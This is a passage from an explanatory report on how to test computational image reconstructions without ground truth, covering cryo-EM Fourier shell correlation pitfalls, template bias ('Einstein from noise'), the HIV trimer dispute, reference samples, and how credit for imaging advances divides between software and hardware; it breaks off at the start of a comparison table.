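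A general improvement in a scan can be misleading. Haller and colleagues applied an experimental program to scans from a 1-tesla machine. It sharpened the boundary between grey and white matter and made deep structures easier to see, but it also distorted the top of the brain, created a small false lesion in the left frontal lobe, enlarged one fluid-filled space and removed another beside it. The usual measures of signal and contrast average over a large area, so they could have risen despite these errors.

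## Testing a reconstruction when there is no better image to compare it with

Users of ptychography, single-molecule microscopy and the Event Horizon Telescope usually have no ground truth to compare their images with, so they rely on indirect tests. Each test catches some errors and misses others.

The table lists eight tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The times vary widely between instruments.

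| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the data the image predicts with the recorded data | Poor fits and some errors in the forward model | Anything in the null space | Seconds to minutes |
| Predict readings left out of the reconstruction | Fitting of noise, and priors that predict those readings wrongly | Detail that none of the readings measure | One to ten extra reconstructions |
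| Reconstruct simulated objects | Programming mistakes, and shapes that the method distorts or invents | Errors that the simulation shares with the reconstruction program | Hours to weeks |
| Compare images from two halves of the data | Random noise | Errors common to both halves | Two extra reconstructions, kept separate from the start |
| Change the prior, the program or the team | Features that depend on one assumption or one person's choices | Assumptions common to every version | Days to months |
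| Image a reference sample | Wrong distances, blur and unknown faults in the machine | Problems that arise only in the real specimen | Hours to days, once someone has made the sample |
| Use a different kind of instrument | Errors specific to the first instrument | Changes to the specimen that affect both | Months to years |
| Check a prediction against later observations | Errors specific to one recording | Errors that persist in the new observations | Often years |

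### Checking the fit and predicting withheld readings

The quickest test is to put the finished image through the forward model and compare the result with the recorded data. The usual score is

χ² = average of [(recorded − predicted) / expected noise]²

A reading that differs from the predicted value by exactly the expected noise contributes 1, so a good fit scores about 1. A much higher score means the image or the forward model is wrong. A much lower score usually means the program has fitted the noise.

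Because χ² averages over all the readings, a local fault may barely change it. If 50 out of 10,000 readings differ from the prediction by three times the expected noise and the rest fit normally, χ² rises only to 1.04. Underestimating the noise by 2% would have the same effect. It is therefore worth also plotting the mismatches across the detector, where 50 bad readings in one corner are easy to see.

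A false feature in the null space doesn't change the predicted data, so this test can't detect it. Withholding some readings from the reconstruction and checking the image against them sometimes can. The toy instrument with three pixels recorded 5 for the sum of the first two and 7 for the sum of the last two. Different priors gave the images (0, 5, 2), (1, 4, 3) and (2, 3, 4), which all fit those readings exactly. Suppose the user had also measured 6 for the sum of the first and third pixels but withheld that reading. The three images predict 2, 4 and 6 for it, so only the last one matches.

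If the withheld reading had been a second measurement of the first two pixels, all three images would have predicted 5 and passed. The test is therefore most useful when the withheld readings measure something that the other readings leave uncertain.

X-ray crystallographers have long judged their models on withheld data. *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis* (Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard statistical version, which divides the data into about ten parts and withholds each in turn, so it requires about ten reconstructions. The ptychographic crystal image took about three days to compute, so testing it this way would take about a month on the same processor.

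### Why simulations share their designer's blind spots

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration used simulated rings, disks and blobs to find out which shapes its programs would distort. Such tests also catch programming mistakes. Their main weakness is that the same people often write the simulation and the reconstruction program, using the same forward model for both.

Suppose an instrument records the sum and the difference of two pixels whose true values are 7 and 3. Unknown to the designer, the detector reads every sum 10% too low, so it records 9 and 4. The program returns 6.5 and 2.5, which fit the recording perfectly. To test the program, the designer simulates a recording with the ideal formula, which gives a sum of 10 and a difference of 4. The program correctly recovers 7 and 3 from these values, so the test succeeds even though every real image is wrong.

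The distorted diffraction patterns in Blackburn's experiment were a problem of this kind. A simulation without the distortion would have given the correct spacings for gold.

A builder can reduce the risk by asking someone else to write the simulation without seeing the reconstruction code. The builder can also add the simulated signal of an object to a real recording, which contains the machine's actual noise and background. This works for MRI and fluorescence, where signals from different objects add. It doesn't work for diffraction patterns, because the waves from the two objects would have interfered before reaching the detector. Even where it works, the simulated signal depends on the builder's forward model.

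### Comparing two halves of the data

The best-studied failures of these tests come from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM). Biologists freeze a thin layer of liquid containing many copies of a protein, then image the copies, which lie at unknown angles. A computer estimates each copy's orientation and combines the images into a three-dimensional map. In a single image, the noise is typically 10 to 100 times as strong as the signal.

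To find out how much of the map is reliable, users compare two halves of the data:

1. Divide the images of the protein into two random halves.
2. Reconstruct a map from each half separately.
3. Take the Fourier transform of both maps.
4. Group the spatial frequencies by fineness, into thin shells around zero frequency.
5. Calculate how well the two maps agree in each shell.

The result is the Fourier shell correlation, or FSC. For flat images the shells become rings, which gives the Fourier ring correlation that Blackburn's team used for ptychography. The formula is

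FSC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the values from the two maps, the star reverses the sign of the phase, and each sum covers one shell. If a shell had only two values, 3 and 4 in one map and 4 and 3 in the other, the FSC would be 24/25, or 0.96. If the second map had 4 and −3 instead, the FSC would be 0.

The FSC is usually close to 1 for coarse detail and falls towards 0 for fine detail, where noise dominates. Most users report the resolution as the level of detail at which the FSC drops below 0.143. *Deep generative modeling for volume reconstruction in cryo-electron microscopy* explains that this threshold was meant to match the standard for resolution in X-ray crystallography.

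The number comes from a short calculation. Let each half-map contain the same signal, with variance S, and independent noise, with variance N. The expected FSC is then S/(S + N). The full map averages the two halves, so its noise variance is N/2, and its correlation with a perfect map would be

√(S / (S + N/2))

Setting this correlation to 0.5, a level taken from crystallography, gives S = N/6 and therefore an FSC of 1/7. At the reported resolution, the noise in the full map has three times the variance of the signal. That resolution is therefore roughly where useful signal runs out, and detail that fine won't look clear.

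The reported resolution may also describe only the best part of the map. Sorzano and colleagues usually found that the resolution at an FSC of 0.143 matched that of the sharpest spot in the map, while the resolution at 0.5 was closer to that of a typical spot. *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* recommends giving resolution to no more than one decimal place, such as 2.7 Å instead of 2.67 Å, because the estimate isn't precise enough for two.

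### How both halves can agree on a false feature

The calculation assumes that anything common to both halves is real. Suppose the specimen contributes no signal at a certain fineness, but the reconstruction program adds the same false feature to both halves. If the feature has variance P, the correlation is

P / (P + N)

The FSC exceeds 1/7 when P is greater than N/6. With N = 6 and P = 2, for example, the FSC is 0.25, so the map appears to pass the test.

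Collecting more data can make the problem worse. Averaging more images reduces the noise but may leave the false feature as strong as before. With P = 1 and N = 24, the FSC is 0.04, so the feature fails the test. With four times as many images, N falls to 6 and the FSC reaches 1/7. With 16 times as many, N falls to 1.5 and the FSC reaches 0.4. The reported resolution improves even though the map contains no real detail.

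A shared mask can make two maps seem to agree more than they do. Before comparing the maps, users often apply a mask that sets everything outside the protein to zero. If the mask has a sharp edge, both maps will contain that edge, which raises their correlation at high spatial frequencies. Sorzano and colleagues found that a tight mask could raise the FSC considerably without improving the map.

The usual safeguard is to process the two halves separately from the start, which cryo-EM users call the gold standard. *Validation, analysis and annotation of cryo-EM structures* reports that most modern programs do this. Separate processing helps, but both halves can still get the same wrong symmetry, the same mask or the same unsuitable images. Neural networks create a similar risk in other instruments. If a network tends to add a blood vessel in a certain part of the brain, it may add one to the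 image from each half of an MRI scan.

Having plenty of data does not rule out false structure either. Sorzano and colleagues give the example of 100,000 images of 200 × 200 pixels, which provide 4 billion readings for 8.6 million unknowns, or about 465 per unknown, compared with 82 in the ptychography example. They conclude that false structure in cryo-EM comes mainly from systematic mistakes, such as wrong orientations, rather than from too many unknowns.

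A direct way to look for false agreement is to destroy the real detail and see whether any agreement remains. Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013), in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, proposed replacing the fine detail in the raw images with noise and repeating the whole reconstruction. If the half-maps still agree at that level of detail, the processing created the agreement. The test requires a complete extra reconstruction and can't reveal errors in the coarser detail, which it leaves unchanged. Sorzano and colleagues found that the most widely used version, in the program RELION, scrambled the finished maps instead of the raw images. This shortcut defeats the purpose of the test because the reconstruction is never run on the scrambled data.

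### Einstein from noise

A well-known demonstration shows how a program can produce a convincing picture from noise alone. An experimenter generates images of random noise, shifts each one to the position where it best matches a photograph of Albert Einstein, and averages the shifted images. The average looks like Einstein. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints a 2009 version that used 1,000 noise images.

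A simpler template shows why this happens. Suppose the template is a strip of 100 pixels, all dark except for one bright pixel, and each noise strip contains random values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Shifting a noise strip to best match the template always places its brightest pixel on the template's bright pixel. The largest of 100 such values is about 2.5 on average. Averaging 1,000 aligned strips leaves that pixel at about 2.5 but shrinks the random scatter in the others to about 0.03, so the false spot is about 80 times as strong as the remaining noise.

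Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, proved that with more complicated templates, the phases of the average approach those of the template as the number of noise images, M, increases. The mean squared error of the phases falls in proportion to 1/M, so a hundred times as many images makes the typical phase error ten times smaller. The phases determine where the edges and outlines lie, so the average resembles Einstein even if some of its striped patterns have the wrong strength. The proof assumes a common type of random noise, but the average stays positively correlated with the template for other types too.

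Giving each half of the data its own independent template helps to prevent this error, but not if someone has already used one template to choose the images. Cryo-EM programs must find protein copies in large, noisy pictures, and many keep the patches that best match an expected shape. In the one-pixel example, suppose the program keeps only patches with a value above 3.8 at the bright position. About one noise patch in 14,000 passes by chance. Those that pass have an average value of about 4.0 there, so averaging them produces a bright spot without any further alignment.

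In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) used standard cryo-EM software to search 1,000 pictures of pure noise for a known protein, and collected 200,000 "particles". The software then sorted these without a template, but its averages still looked like views of the protein. In a three-dimensional version of the test, 20,000 patches of noise produced a map whose correlation with the template was 0.9. Topaz, a widely used neural network for finding particles, also produced repeatable structure from noise. Starting the final reconstruction from a neutral guess is therefore not enough to prevent bias if an earlier step used a strong prior.

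### The dispute over the HIV trimer

The same problem was central to a dispute over the envelope trimer, the spike that HIV uses to enter human cells. The spike is made of three copies of the same unit. Vaccine designers wanted to know its shape because antibodies that block the virus have to attach to it.

*Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012) presented a cryo-EM map at about 11 Å resolution that showed a cage-like structure with an empty center. Youdong Mao and colleagues published another structure in 2013, and Richard Henderson, Sriram Subramaniam and Marin van Heel wrote separate criticisms. The main question was whether the images contained the protein or only noise that had been selected and aligned using a template. Mao's team defended the structure in a reply.

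In October 2013, three papers reported a different shape, one from the US National Cancer Institute and two from a collaboration between the Scripps Research Institute and Weill Cornell Medical College. Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that the new structures resembled one another and that some scientists wanted the earlier paper retracted. The disputed map had an empty space at its core. The cancer institute's cryo-EM map, which had a resolution of about 6 Å, showed three helices there, according to the abstract on Proteopedia, an online encyclopedia of protein structures.

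Subramaniam was an author of that paper, so it wasn't a neutral check. The other collaboration has stronger evidence because it obtained the structure by both cryo-EM and X-ray crystallography, as NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer* describes. Crystallographers measure X-rays scattered by a crystal of the protein and don't have to find faint copies of it in noisy pictures, so the mistake the critics suspected couldn't have produced the same helices in the crystal structure.

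The disputed map was of an uncut, membrane-bound precursor of the protein, while the crystal contained a soluble version already cut into its working parts. This weakened the comparison because the two forms could have had different shapes. Pan (2020) later found that the protein in another complex closely matched the crystal and cryo-EM structures. This evidence, together with the demonstrations that templates can produce structure from noise, strongly favours the three helices. Sorzano and colleagues now cite the disputed map as a famous example of the danger of using an outside reference to choose images.

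### Removing part of the prior

Sometimes a template is the only practical way to align the images, especially for small proteins, which scatter few electrons. A user can then delete a known part of the template and check whether it appears in the reconstruction. If the part appears in the right place, the program can't have copied it from the template.

In *Improved cryo-EM reconstruction of sub-50 kDa complexes using 2D template matching*, Zhang, Grant and Grigorieff (2026) started with a template of a small enzyme bound to ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. They removed the ATP, two metal ions and six of the enzyme's amino acids from the template, then used it to select and align 7,353 images. All the removed parts reappeared in the map, though some less clearly than others. An earlier reconstruction by other researchers used 74,413 images from the same data set but did not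 resolve the pocket that holds the ATP.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the template still influenced the result. They compared the density (the brightness of the map) in a region when the template included it and when it didn't:

Ω = (density with − density without) / density with

If a region has a density of 100 when the template includes it and 50 when the template omits it, Ω is 50%. The measured values ranged from 46% to 53%, so roughly half the density in the tested regions depended on the template including them.

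They then made 36 templates, each missing a different set of about ten building blocks, and repeated the search with each one. They combined the results into one map, taking each region only from the reconstruction whose template had lacked it. This map agreed with the known structure to 3.5 Å, while the ordinary test had given an estimate of 2.6 Å for a map made with a nearly complete template. Gaps and internal edges in the combined map also reduce the measured agreement, so template bias doesn't explain the whole difference.

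Zhang and colleagues also found a danger in selecting images to maximize the FSC. When they relaxed their criteria and accepted 13,669 images, the restored parts became less clear. They warn that adding poor images can raise the FSC while blurring the small features that a drug designer needs to see.

Replacing the whole prior is a broader test. Zhang and colleagues repeated one search with a template predicted by AlphaFold3, an AI program that predicts protein structures. The predicted and measured templates differed by only 0.45 Å on average, but small details from each template appeared in its reconstruction. A user who had tried only one template could have mistaken those details for data. In a much harsher version of this test, the ring in M87 appeared even with a prior trained on faces.

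Changing the program can reveal mistakes that changing the template doesn't. Sorzano and colleagues found that two cryo-EM programs could assign different orientations to up to half the images in a data set. Even repeated runs of one program can give different results, so the researchers recommend several runs and, ideally, programs based on different mathematics. Matching results can still be wrong, because similar programs can make similar mistakes. The Event Horizon Telescope's blind teams could also have agreed on a wrong image, since they worked from the same recordings.

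### Reference samples with known spacing

A reference sample tests the real machine, including faults that nobody thought to simulate. For single-molecule microscopy, the standard sample is a ruler made of DNA origami, in which short strands of DNA fold a long loop of DNA into a stiff shape with places for dyes at chosen positions. According to *Nanorulers for Super‐Resolution Microscopy* (Beliu, Szalai and colleagues, 2026), the folding takes a few hours and produces billions of copies.

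To test accuracy, a user images many rulers and compares the average measured distance between the dyes with the designed distance. The scatter of positions around each site shows the precision. *Heterogeneity in extracellular vesicle secretion by single human macrophages* reports a typical measurement of 31.1 ± 3.4 nanometres between two dyes designed to be 30 nanometres apart. *Using DNA origami nanorulers as traceable distance measurement standards* (Raab, Jusuk and colleagues, 2018) describes work with Germany's national metrology institute on rulers whose lengths users can trace to the official metre.

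Rulers can also show which part of an experiment limits the detail. Beliu and colleagues describe a test in which researchers attached different labels to targets at known positions. Bulky antibodies prevented them from separating targets less than 30 nanometres apart, while much smaller labels caused almost no error. Another group built a portable microscope for less than $500 and used a ruler to show that it could separate sites 260 nanometres apart.

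The ruler typically has an error of 0.5 to 1 nanometre, because the DNA bends and the dye sits on a flexible link. This is negligible for a spacing of 30 nanometres but not for tests at the smallest spacings. To check RESI, researchers placed pairs of docking strands only 7 ångströms (0.7 nanometres) apart. Seeing two separate sites is good evidence that the method works at that scale. But if a single measured distance were off by a few ångströms, the user couldn't tell whether the error came from the microscope or the ruler.

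A ruler lies flat on clean glass, without the crowding and background light inside a cell, so many laboratories also use nuclear pores, the channels through which molecules enter and leave the nucleus. One of their proteins, NUP96, forms two parallel rings of eight clusters, 46 nanometres apart. *Model‐free machine learning‐based 3D single molecule localisation microscopy* used these rings to compare its learned method with DECODE and another neural network. Nuclear pores test the labelling and the microscope in a real cell, but their shape is fixed, so they can't show how a program handles an unfamiliar shape.

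That is a serious gap when testing a learned prior, because a network trained on complete rings might produce a perfect ring from very poor data. A better sample would be a DNA ruler with one site deliberately missing from a regular pattern. If the network fills in the missing site, it is relying on its prior where the data contradict it.

Ptychographers can use crystals with known spacings, such as the gold that revealed the distorted patterns. Astronomers can't put an object of known shape in the sky, so they have to rely more on simulations and later observations.

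### What uncertainty maps can show

An uncertainty map marks how far each pixel might be from its true value. One way to make it is to generate many images that fit the data and measure how much they differ. This misses errors that all the images share. If a program always selects images with the smallest total brightness, its images of the toy object will all be close to (0, 5, 2). The map will show little uncertainty, although the true object is (2, 3, 4). Iagaru and colleagues warn that a network that generates unrealistic images can likewise make a hallucination look certain.

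A second approach is to calibrate the map on scans with known ground truth. The program predicts a range for each pixel, then widens or narrows the ranges until a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the true value. *QUTCC* (2025) does this with a neural network. In one undersampled MRI scan, both *QUTCC* and an older method drew a feature that wasn't in the ground truth, and both maps showed high uncertainty there. *QUTCC* gave a slightly narrower range around the false feature. The paper presents this as locating the uncertain area more precisely, but a narrower range could also make a false feature look more trustworthy.

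An image can meet the 90% rate and still show a false blood vessel. In an image of 320 × 320 pixels, about 10,000 of the 102,400 pixels could lie outside their ranges, and a false vessel 3 pixels wide and 20 long would cover only 60. The rate also holds only for scans like those used in the calibration.

Another approach is to reject images that don't fit the data well enough. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) calculates which images are statistically compatible with the X-ray views taken so far. It then generates images with a diffusion model and flags any outside this set as hallucinations. It repeats the check as the scanner adds views.

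This definition of a hallucination leaves out the hardest ones to find, which are plausible details that fit the data but aren't in the object. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* points out that common scores for image quality and realism don't directly measure whether the visible details are true, so they don't solve this problem.

A single example like the *QUTCC* scan shows that a map can flag a false feature, but not how often it will. Before relying on a map, a user should know what share of false features it flags and what share of real ones it flags by mistake. Suppose it flags 90% of false features and 5% of real ones, and that 1% of the visible features are false. Of 10,000 features, 100 are false, and the map flags 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 495 real ones, so only about 15% of its warnings are correct. The map might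 still be useful for choosing what to scan again, but a warning would be a poor reason to dismiss a finding.

### Rare objects are the hardest case

A learned prior reflects how often things appear in its training data. Suppose a certain lesion occurs in one scan in 1,000, and in an undersampled scan it looks much like a normal blood vessel. Even if the recorded data are 100 times more likely with the lesion than with the vessel, the odds of a lesion are only 100 to 999, or about 9%. A program that draws the most probable image will therefore draw the vessel, which is correct for most patients but misses the lesion when there is one. Things that never appear in the training data are even harder to recover, and new instruments are often built to find them.

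Hand-written priors can also erase real detail, but they do this whether the detail is common or rare, so a builder can predict the problem and test for it.

Average scores hardly change when a program gets every rare case wrong, and testing rare cases separately requires many scans. To be 95% confident that a program misses fewer than 1% of lesions of a rare type, a researcher would need to test about 300 of them without a miss. If the lesion appears in one of every 1,000 scans, finding 300 would take about 300,000 scans. The whole fastMRI collection has about 8,600 scans, so it would contain about nine of these lesions.

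Researchers can test a reconstruction method by adding simulated lesions to ordinary scans, but this only covers the kinds of lesions they think to simulate. When a real image shows something unexpected, the user can reconstruct the image again with a weaker prior and check whether a version without the feature fits the data equally well. If it does, only a new measurement can determine whether the feature is real.

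### Tests that faster computers cannot hurry

Faster computers can shorten every test that reuses existing data. A laboratory with enough processors could try hundreds of simulated objects, priors and withheld subsets of the data at the same time. It could also have AI programs write competing reconstruction methods, though the methods might share assumptions if the programs were trained on the same papers and code.

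Computing is only one of the limits on testing with reference samples. Someone still has to prepare the sample and record it on the actual microscope, and a DNA-PAINT recording of the kind described earlier takes 50 minutes regardless of processing speed. For a new kind of specimen, a suitable reference may not exist yet.

Checking an image with a different instrument usually takes much longer. The map with the empty centre appeared in August 2012, and the competing HIV structures followed 14 months later. That was fairly quick because cryo-EM and X-ray crystallography already existed, although the researchers still had to produce a stable protein and grow crystals. If no other instrument can resolve the same detail, the best check of the image has to wait until someone builds one.

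How soon a later observation can test a reconstruction depends on the object as well as the instrument. Astronomers had to wait for the gas around M87's black hole to move and for new telescopes to join the array before they could check whether the ring in the image kept its size. A doctor who sees a doubtful spot on a fast MRI scan can order a slower scan the same day, but may need months to find out whether the spot grows.

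## Separating the share of software from the share of hardware

Software may have contributed little to an image that passes its tests, because the machine may have gained a new detector, dye or clock at about the same time as the new program. Anyone hoping to repeat the success on another machine needs to know which of these changes were necessary.

### A procedure for judging "only software"

1. Run the new algorithm on old data. If it produces the new result, the old machine had already recorded enough.
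2. Run the old algorithm on new data. If that produces the new result, the new hardware was enough.
3. List every part that the result needed, find out when each became good enough for the job, and see which arrived last.

The first two steps can give separate figures for software and hardware. Suppose a new algorithm alone improves the resolution from 4 Å to 3 Å, a factor of 1.33, and a new detector alone improves it from 4 Å to 2 Å, a factor of 2. If the two together give 1.5 Å, the total factor is 2.67, which is 1.33 × 2, so each part can be credited with its own factor.

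In the 2018 images of molybdenum disulfide by Jiang and colleagues, the new detector gave only the usual resolution with conventional imaging. So did ptychography when it used only the central disc of the diffraction pattern, which was most of the useful data earlier cameras had recorded. Combining the new detector with ptychography improved the resolution by a factor of 2.5. Whichever is added last appears to deserve all the credit, so assigning software a percentage of this improvement would be meaningless.

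Dates can mislead too. A part may exist for decades before it is fast or cheap enough to use, and programmers seldom write software for data that nobody can record. A program that appears soon after a detector may have been worth writing only because the detector existed.

### Ptychography with X-rays and with electrons

Hoppe proposed ptychography in 1969, but by 1982 he called it one of his "nearly forgotten old ideas". Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault attribute much of the delay to computers with too little memory and power in *Ptychography: A solution to the phase problem* (2021). A direct method from 1992 could reconstruct any object in principle, but the beam had to move in steps as small as the detail the user wanted to see. At half an ångström per step, covering a square 10 nanometres wide takes 40,000 patterns. Slow cameras and unstable microscopes made this harder, and the first electron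 images were typically 32 × 32 pixels, according to *Simultaneous atomic-resolution electron ptychography and Z-contrast imaging of light and heavy elements*.

In 2004 Faulkner and Rodenburg introduced an iterative algorithm that needed only overlapping patches. With steps of 5 Å, the same square takes 400 patterns. An X-ray experiment made the method practical in 2007, using a type of synchrotron (a large ring that produces bright X-rays) whose beam was already coherent enough. The algorithm was therefore the last major part to arrive for X-rays, which is a strong reason to credit software. Faulkner and Rodenburg also filed a broad patent in 2004. Guizar-Sicairos and Thibault expected it to expire in 2026, and thought its owner's efforts to protect it would keep hindering the sharing of programs until then.

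Electron microscopes also needed a detector that could record both the bright centre of each pattern and its faint outer region. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a pixel in a conventional CCD camera could record about 20 electrons per frame before it saturated. Their electron microscope pixel-array detector, or EMPAD, could handle about 31,000 electrons per pixel in a millisecond at 80 keV, with noise equal to a fiftieth of an electron.

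The EMPAD dates from 2016. It has 128 × 128 pixels and records 1,100 frames a second, according to Miao. A scan of 128 × 128 positions takes 15 seconds at that speed but 27 minutes at ten frames a second. If the specimen drifts by 1 Å a minute, it moves 0.25 Å during the fast scan and 27 Å during the slow one. Suh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Development of electron ptychography from algorithms, detectors to its applications*, credit direct detectors like the EMPAD with making electron ptychography practical. One recent model records up to 120,000 frames a second.

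An earlier experiment had improved resolution without such a detector, by running the ePIE algorithm on data from a CCD camera in a 30 keV scanning electron microscope. The microscope's normal resolution was 1.2 nanometres, but *4D-STEM Ptychography for Electron-Beam-Sensitive Materials* reports that the reconstruction showed planes of gold atoms 0.236 nanometres apart. A new algorithm and an older type of camera were thus enough to exceed the resolution of a poor lens, but exceeding that of the best lenses also required the new detector.

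### Which hardware the 2024 microscope still needed

The 0.44 Å resolution achieved in 2024 without an aberration corrector is a popular example of software replacing hardware. *4D-TEMPO* (Duraiswami and Zhang, 2026), which reanalyzed the public data, reports that the microscope was a 200 keV Talos with an EMPAD. Software compensated for the lens aberrations, but it needed data from the EMPAD, a detector that most conventional microscopes lack.

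University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Reimagining electron microscopy* (2024) prices such detectors at a few hundred thousand dollars and an aberration-corrected microscope at up to $7 million. The second price includes the whole microscope, so it can't be used to compare a detector with a corrector alone. A laboratory that already owns a suitable conventional microscope could still save millions. The 0.44 Å result comes close to the 0.39 Å that Jiang and colleagues achieved with a corrector, though their 80 keV electrons had a wavelength about 1.7 times as long, which made fine detail harder to resolve.

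Duraiswami and Zhang reanalyzed old data with a new algorithm. Their program reached about the same resolution as the published reconstruction, between 0.41 and 0.49 Å depending on its random starting values, compared with 0.46 Å on the same measure. The new program took 381 seconds instead of 16.7 hours.

That is 158 times faster, but the comparison favors the new program. When Duraiswami and Zhang ran the older program with some patterns withheld, it predicted those patterns best after about 1,000 of its 9,000 rounds and then got slightly worse. A user who stopped there would have waited just under two hours, which reduces the speed-up to about 18 times.

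The new program produced a sharp image without an accurate description of the lens. It estimated the lens's main flaw, spherical aberration, at about 0 in one recording and 0.15 millimetres in another, although the manufacturer gives 1.1 millimetres. The modelled beam could be adjusted enough to make up for the difference. A user can therefore trust such a program to compensate for a lens's flaws even if its estimates of them are wrong.

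### Labels that take turns

Betzig proposed the principle of localization microscopy in 1995. Researchers had been finding the centres of blurred spots since the 1980s, but they lacked a practical way to make densely packed molecules in a cell light up in turn. A suitable light-activated protein appeared in 2002, and Hess and colleagues used it in one of the first demonstrations in 2006.

A new algorithm could not have produced those maps from older recordings. On a surface with 10,000 labels per square micrometre, about 700 molecules share each blurred spot if they all glow at once. Even the first neural networks for crowded frames needed an average of less than one glowing molecule per spot. Ordinary curve fitting was enough to analyse the new recordings, so most of the original advance came from chemistry.

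Sensitive cameras also helped. From about 2001, laboratories could buy cameras that multiplied each electron before reading it out, which made faint signals stand out from the electronic noise. In Thompson and colleagues' formula, raising the noise from 2 to 10 photons per pixel increases the error from 4.5 to 9.5 nanometres for the 1,000-photon molecule in the earlier example, and from 11 to 35 nanometres for a molecule that sends only 250 photons. With a noisier camera, the first maps would have been much blurrier, but many would still have beaten the diffraction limit.

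Software later made a separate contribution by speeding up the analysis and handling more crowded frames. Sage's public challenges measured this contribution fairly because every program analyzed the same recordings.

### Dishes, clocks and recorders

For the black hole image, the telescopes' clocks had to stay in step to a small fraction of a wave cycle, which lasts 4.3 trillionths of a second at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres. The atmosphere limits astronomers to averaging the signal over a few seconds, and hydrogen masers, a type of atomic clock from 1960, are steady enough for that long. Some sites still had to install them, but the technology was old.

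Two newer parts made the signal strong enough. ALMA, in Chile, is an array of dozens of dishes, and engineers built a system that adds their signals in phase so that they act as one large dish. About 37 of its 12-metre dishes took part in 2017. Recorders had also become faster, storing 32 gigabits a second at each site compared with about 4 in 2007. The noise in a reading from two telescopes is proportional to

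1/√(A₁ × A₂ × B × t)

where A₁ and A₂ are the collecting areas, B is the range of radio frequencies recorded and t is the averaging time. Replacing one 12-metre dish with 37 reduces the noise by a factor of about 6, and recording eight times as much bandwidth reduces it by a further 2.8. The older equipment would have needed about 300 times as long to match this, and the air scrambles the phase long before then.

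CLEAN, an algorithm from 1974, produced a ring from the 2017 recordings, but it needed an extra error allowance of 10%. The ring therefore did not depend on the newer algorithms, although they gave a sharper ring and a useful check.

Running newer methods on older data was less successful. Astronomers had observed M87 between 2009 and 2013 with three or four sites, too few to make an image. In 2020 they fitted a ring to these recordings. Its diameter agreed with the 2017 result, and its bright side seemed to have moved over the years. This was valuable new information, but to get it the astronomers had to assume the ring that the larger array had revealed.

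### Why MRI comes closest to a pure software advance

Recht and colleagues deleted lines from existing hospital knee scans and reconstructed the images with a new learned model. Radiologists reached almost the same diagnoses from the reconstructed images, and the scanner did not have to change.

Much of the speed still depends on coil arrays, which hospitals have had since the 1990s. The coils get little credit for the recent improvement because they came earlier, but the scores in the first fastMRI challenge suggest that a system built without them would lose most of that improvement.

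The training scans are also easy to overlook. At 3 to 4 minutes each, the 1,594 knee scans in fastMRI took roughly 90 hours, not counting the time to position the patients. A learned prior is partly a record of earlier measurements, so software alone can't transfer the method to a new kind of scanner that has no archive of scans. The large public collection mainly let many more teams develop and compare methods. It wasn't strictly necessary, since some early networks trained on scans from only a few dozen people.

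### Cryo-electron microscopy improved on both sides

Until about 2012, most cryo-EM users recorded images on film or on cameras that first turned the electrons into light, which blurred the signal. Direct detectors register the electrons themselves, and fast ones can count them individually. Mooney (2025) says in *Microscopes and Cameras for Cryo-EM* that direct detection made the signal clear enough for software to sort and align images of separate proteins, so users no longer needed crystals. Mooney works for Gatan, which sells such cameras. But Biohub, the research organization that funded the laser phase plate, also credits better cameras with opening up the field.

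The direct detector's speed was as important as its clarity. The electron beam makes frozen proteins move while the camera is recording. If a protein moves 4 Å during one long exposure, the image smears and no program can fully restore it. A direct detector can split the exposure into 40 frames, so that the protein moves about 0.1 Å in each, and a program can line up the frames before adding them.

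Programs for aligning frames appeared at almost the same time as the detectors, because there was little to align before then. RELION, which handles the later sorting and averaging, came out in 2012. In December 2013, researchers published the structure of a heat-sensing protein at 3.4 Å, which they had determined using the new detectors and software. The credit can't be usefully divided between the camera and the software in this case, since neither could do its part of the job alone.

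### The laser phase plate supplied contrast that was missing

By contrast, the laser phase plate, which researchers at Berkeley and Biohub announced in June 2026, is new hardware that improved images with existing software.

A small protein barely absorbs electrons but slightly delays their wave. If the delay is φ radians, the wave behind the protein is roughly 1 + iφ, where 1 is the unscattered part and iφ is the scattered part. These parts are a quarter of a cycle apart, so the brightness hardly changes. A phase plate shifts the unscattered part by a quarter of a cycle, which turns the wave into i + iφ and its brightness into (1 + φ)². For φ = 0.05, the protein becomes about 10% brighter than its surroundings.

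Without a phase plate, microscopists get contrast by putting the image slightly out of focus. This gives poor contrast in the coarse outlines that a program needs to find and align a small protein. Material phase plates charge up and degrade in the electron beam, so in 2010 Müller and Glaeser proposed using light instead. According to Optics and Photonics News' *Ultra-Intense Laser Sharpens Electron Microscopy*, the Berkeley device bounces a 12-watt laser beam between two mirrors until its power reaches 80 kilowatts, then focuses it to a spot 6.7 micrometres across.

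The Berkeley team imaged three samples of aldolase and three of haemoglobin, with the laser on and off. The resolution improved in all six, with a larger gain for haemoglobin, which is less than half as heavy as aldolase. Biohub's *Making the invisible visible* reports an improvement of up to 44%. Petrov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Laser phase plate improves structure determination of small proteins by cryo-EM*, used standard reconstruction procedures, so the comparison is a good test of old algorithms on new data. Part of the gain still depended on those programs, which could correct movement, sort the proteins and align them more accurately when the images had more contrast.

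Better software for existing microscopes could not have supplied all of that contrast at the same dose. Pelz (2026) explains in *Zernike-efficient phase contrast with a scanned electron probe* that, for thin specimens that mainly delay the electron wave, a scanned beam with a detector far behind the specimen captures at most half as much phase information per electron as an ideal phase-plate microscope. Even a perfect ptychography program would therefore need at least twice as many electrons for the same precision, and frozen proteins tolerate few. Pelz proposes adding a phase plate to the scanned beam, but most versions would require optics that nobody has yet demonstrated.

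The table compares all six cases. The delay runs from a clear proposal to a convincing result, so it depends on the chosen starting point.

| Case | Old machine | New parts | Algorithm | Delay |
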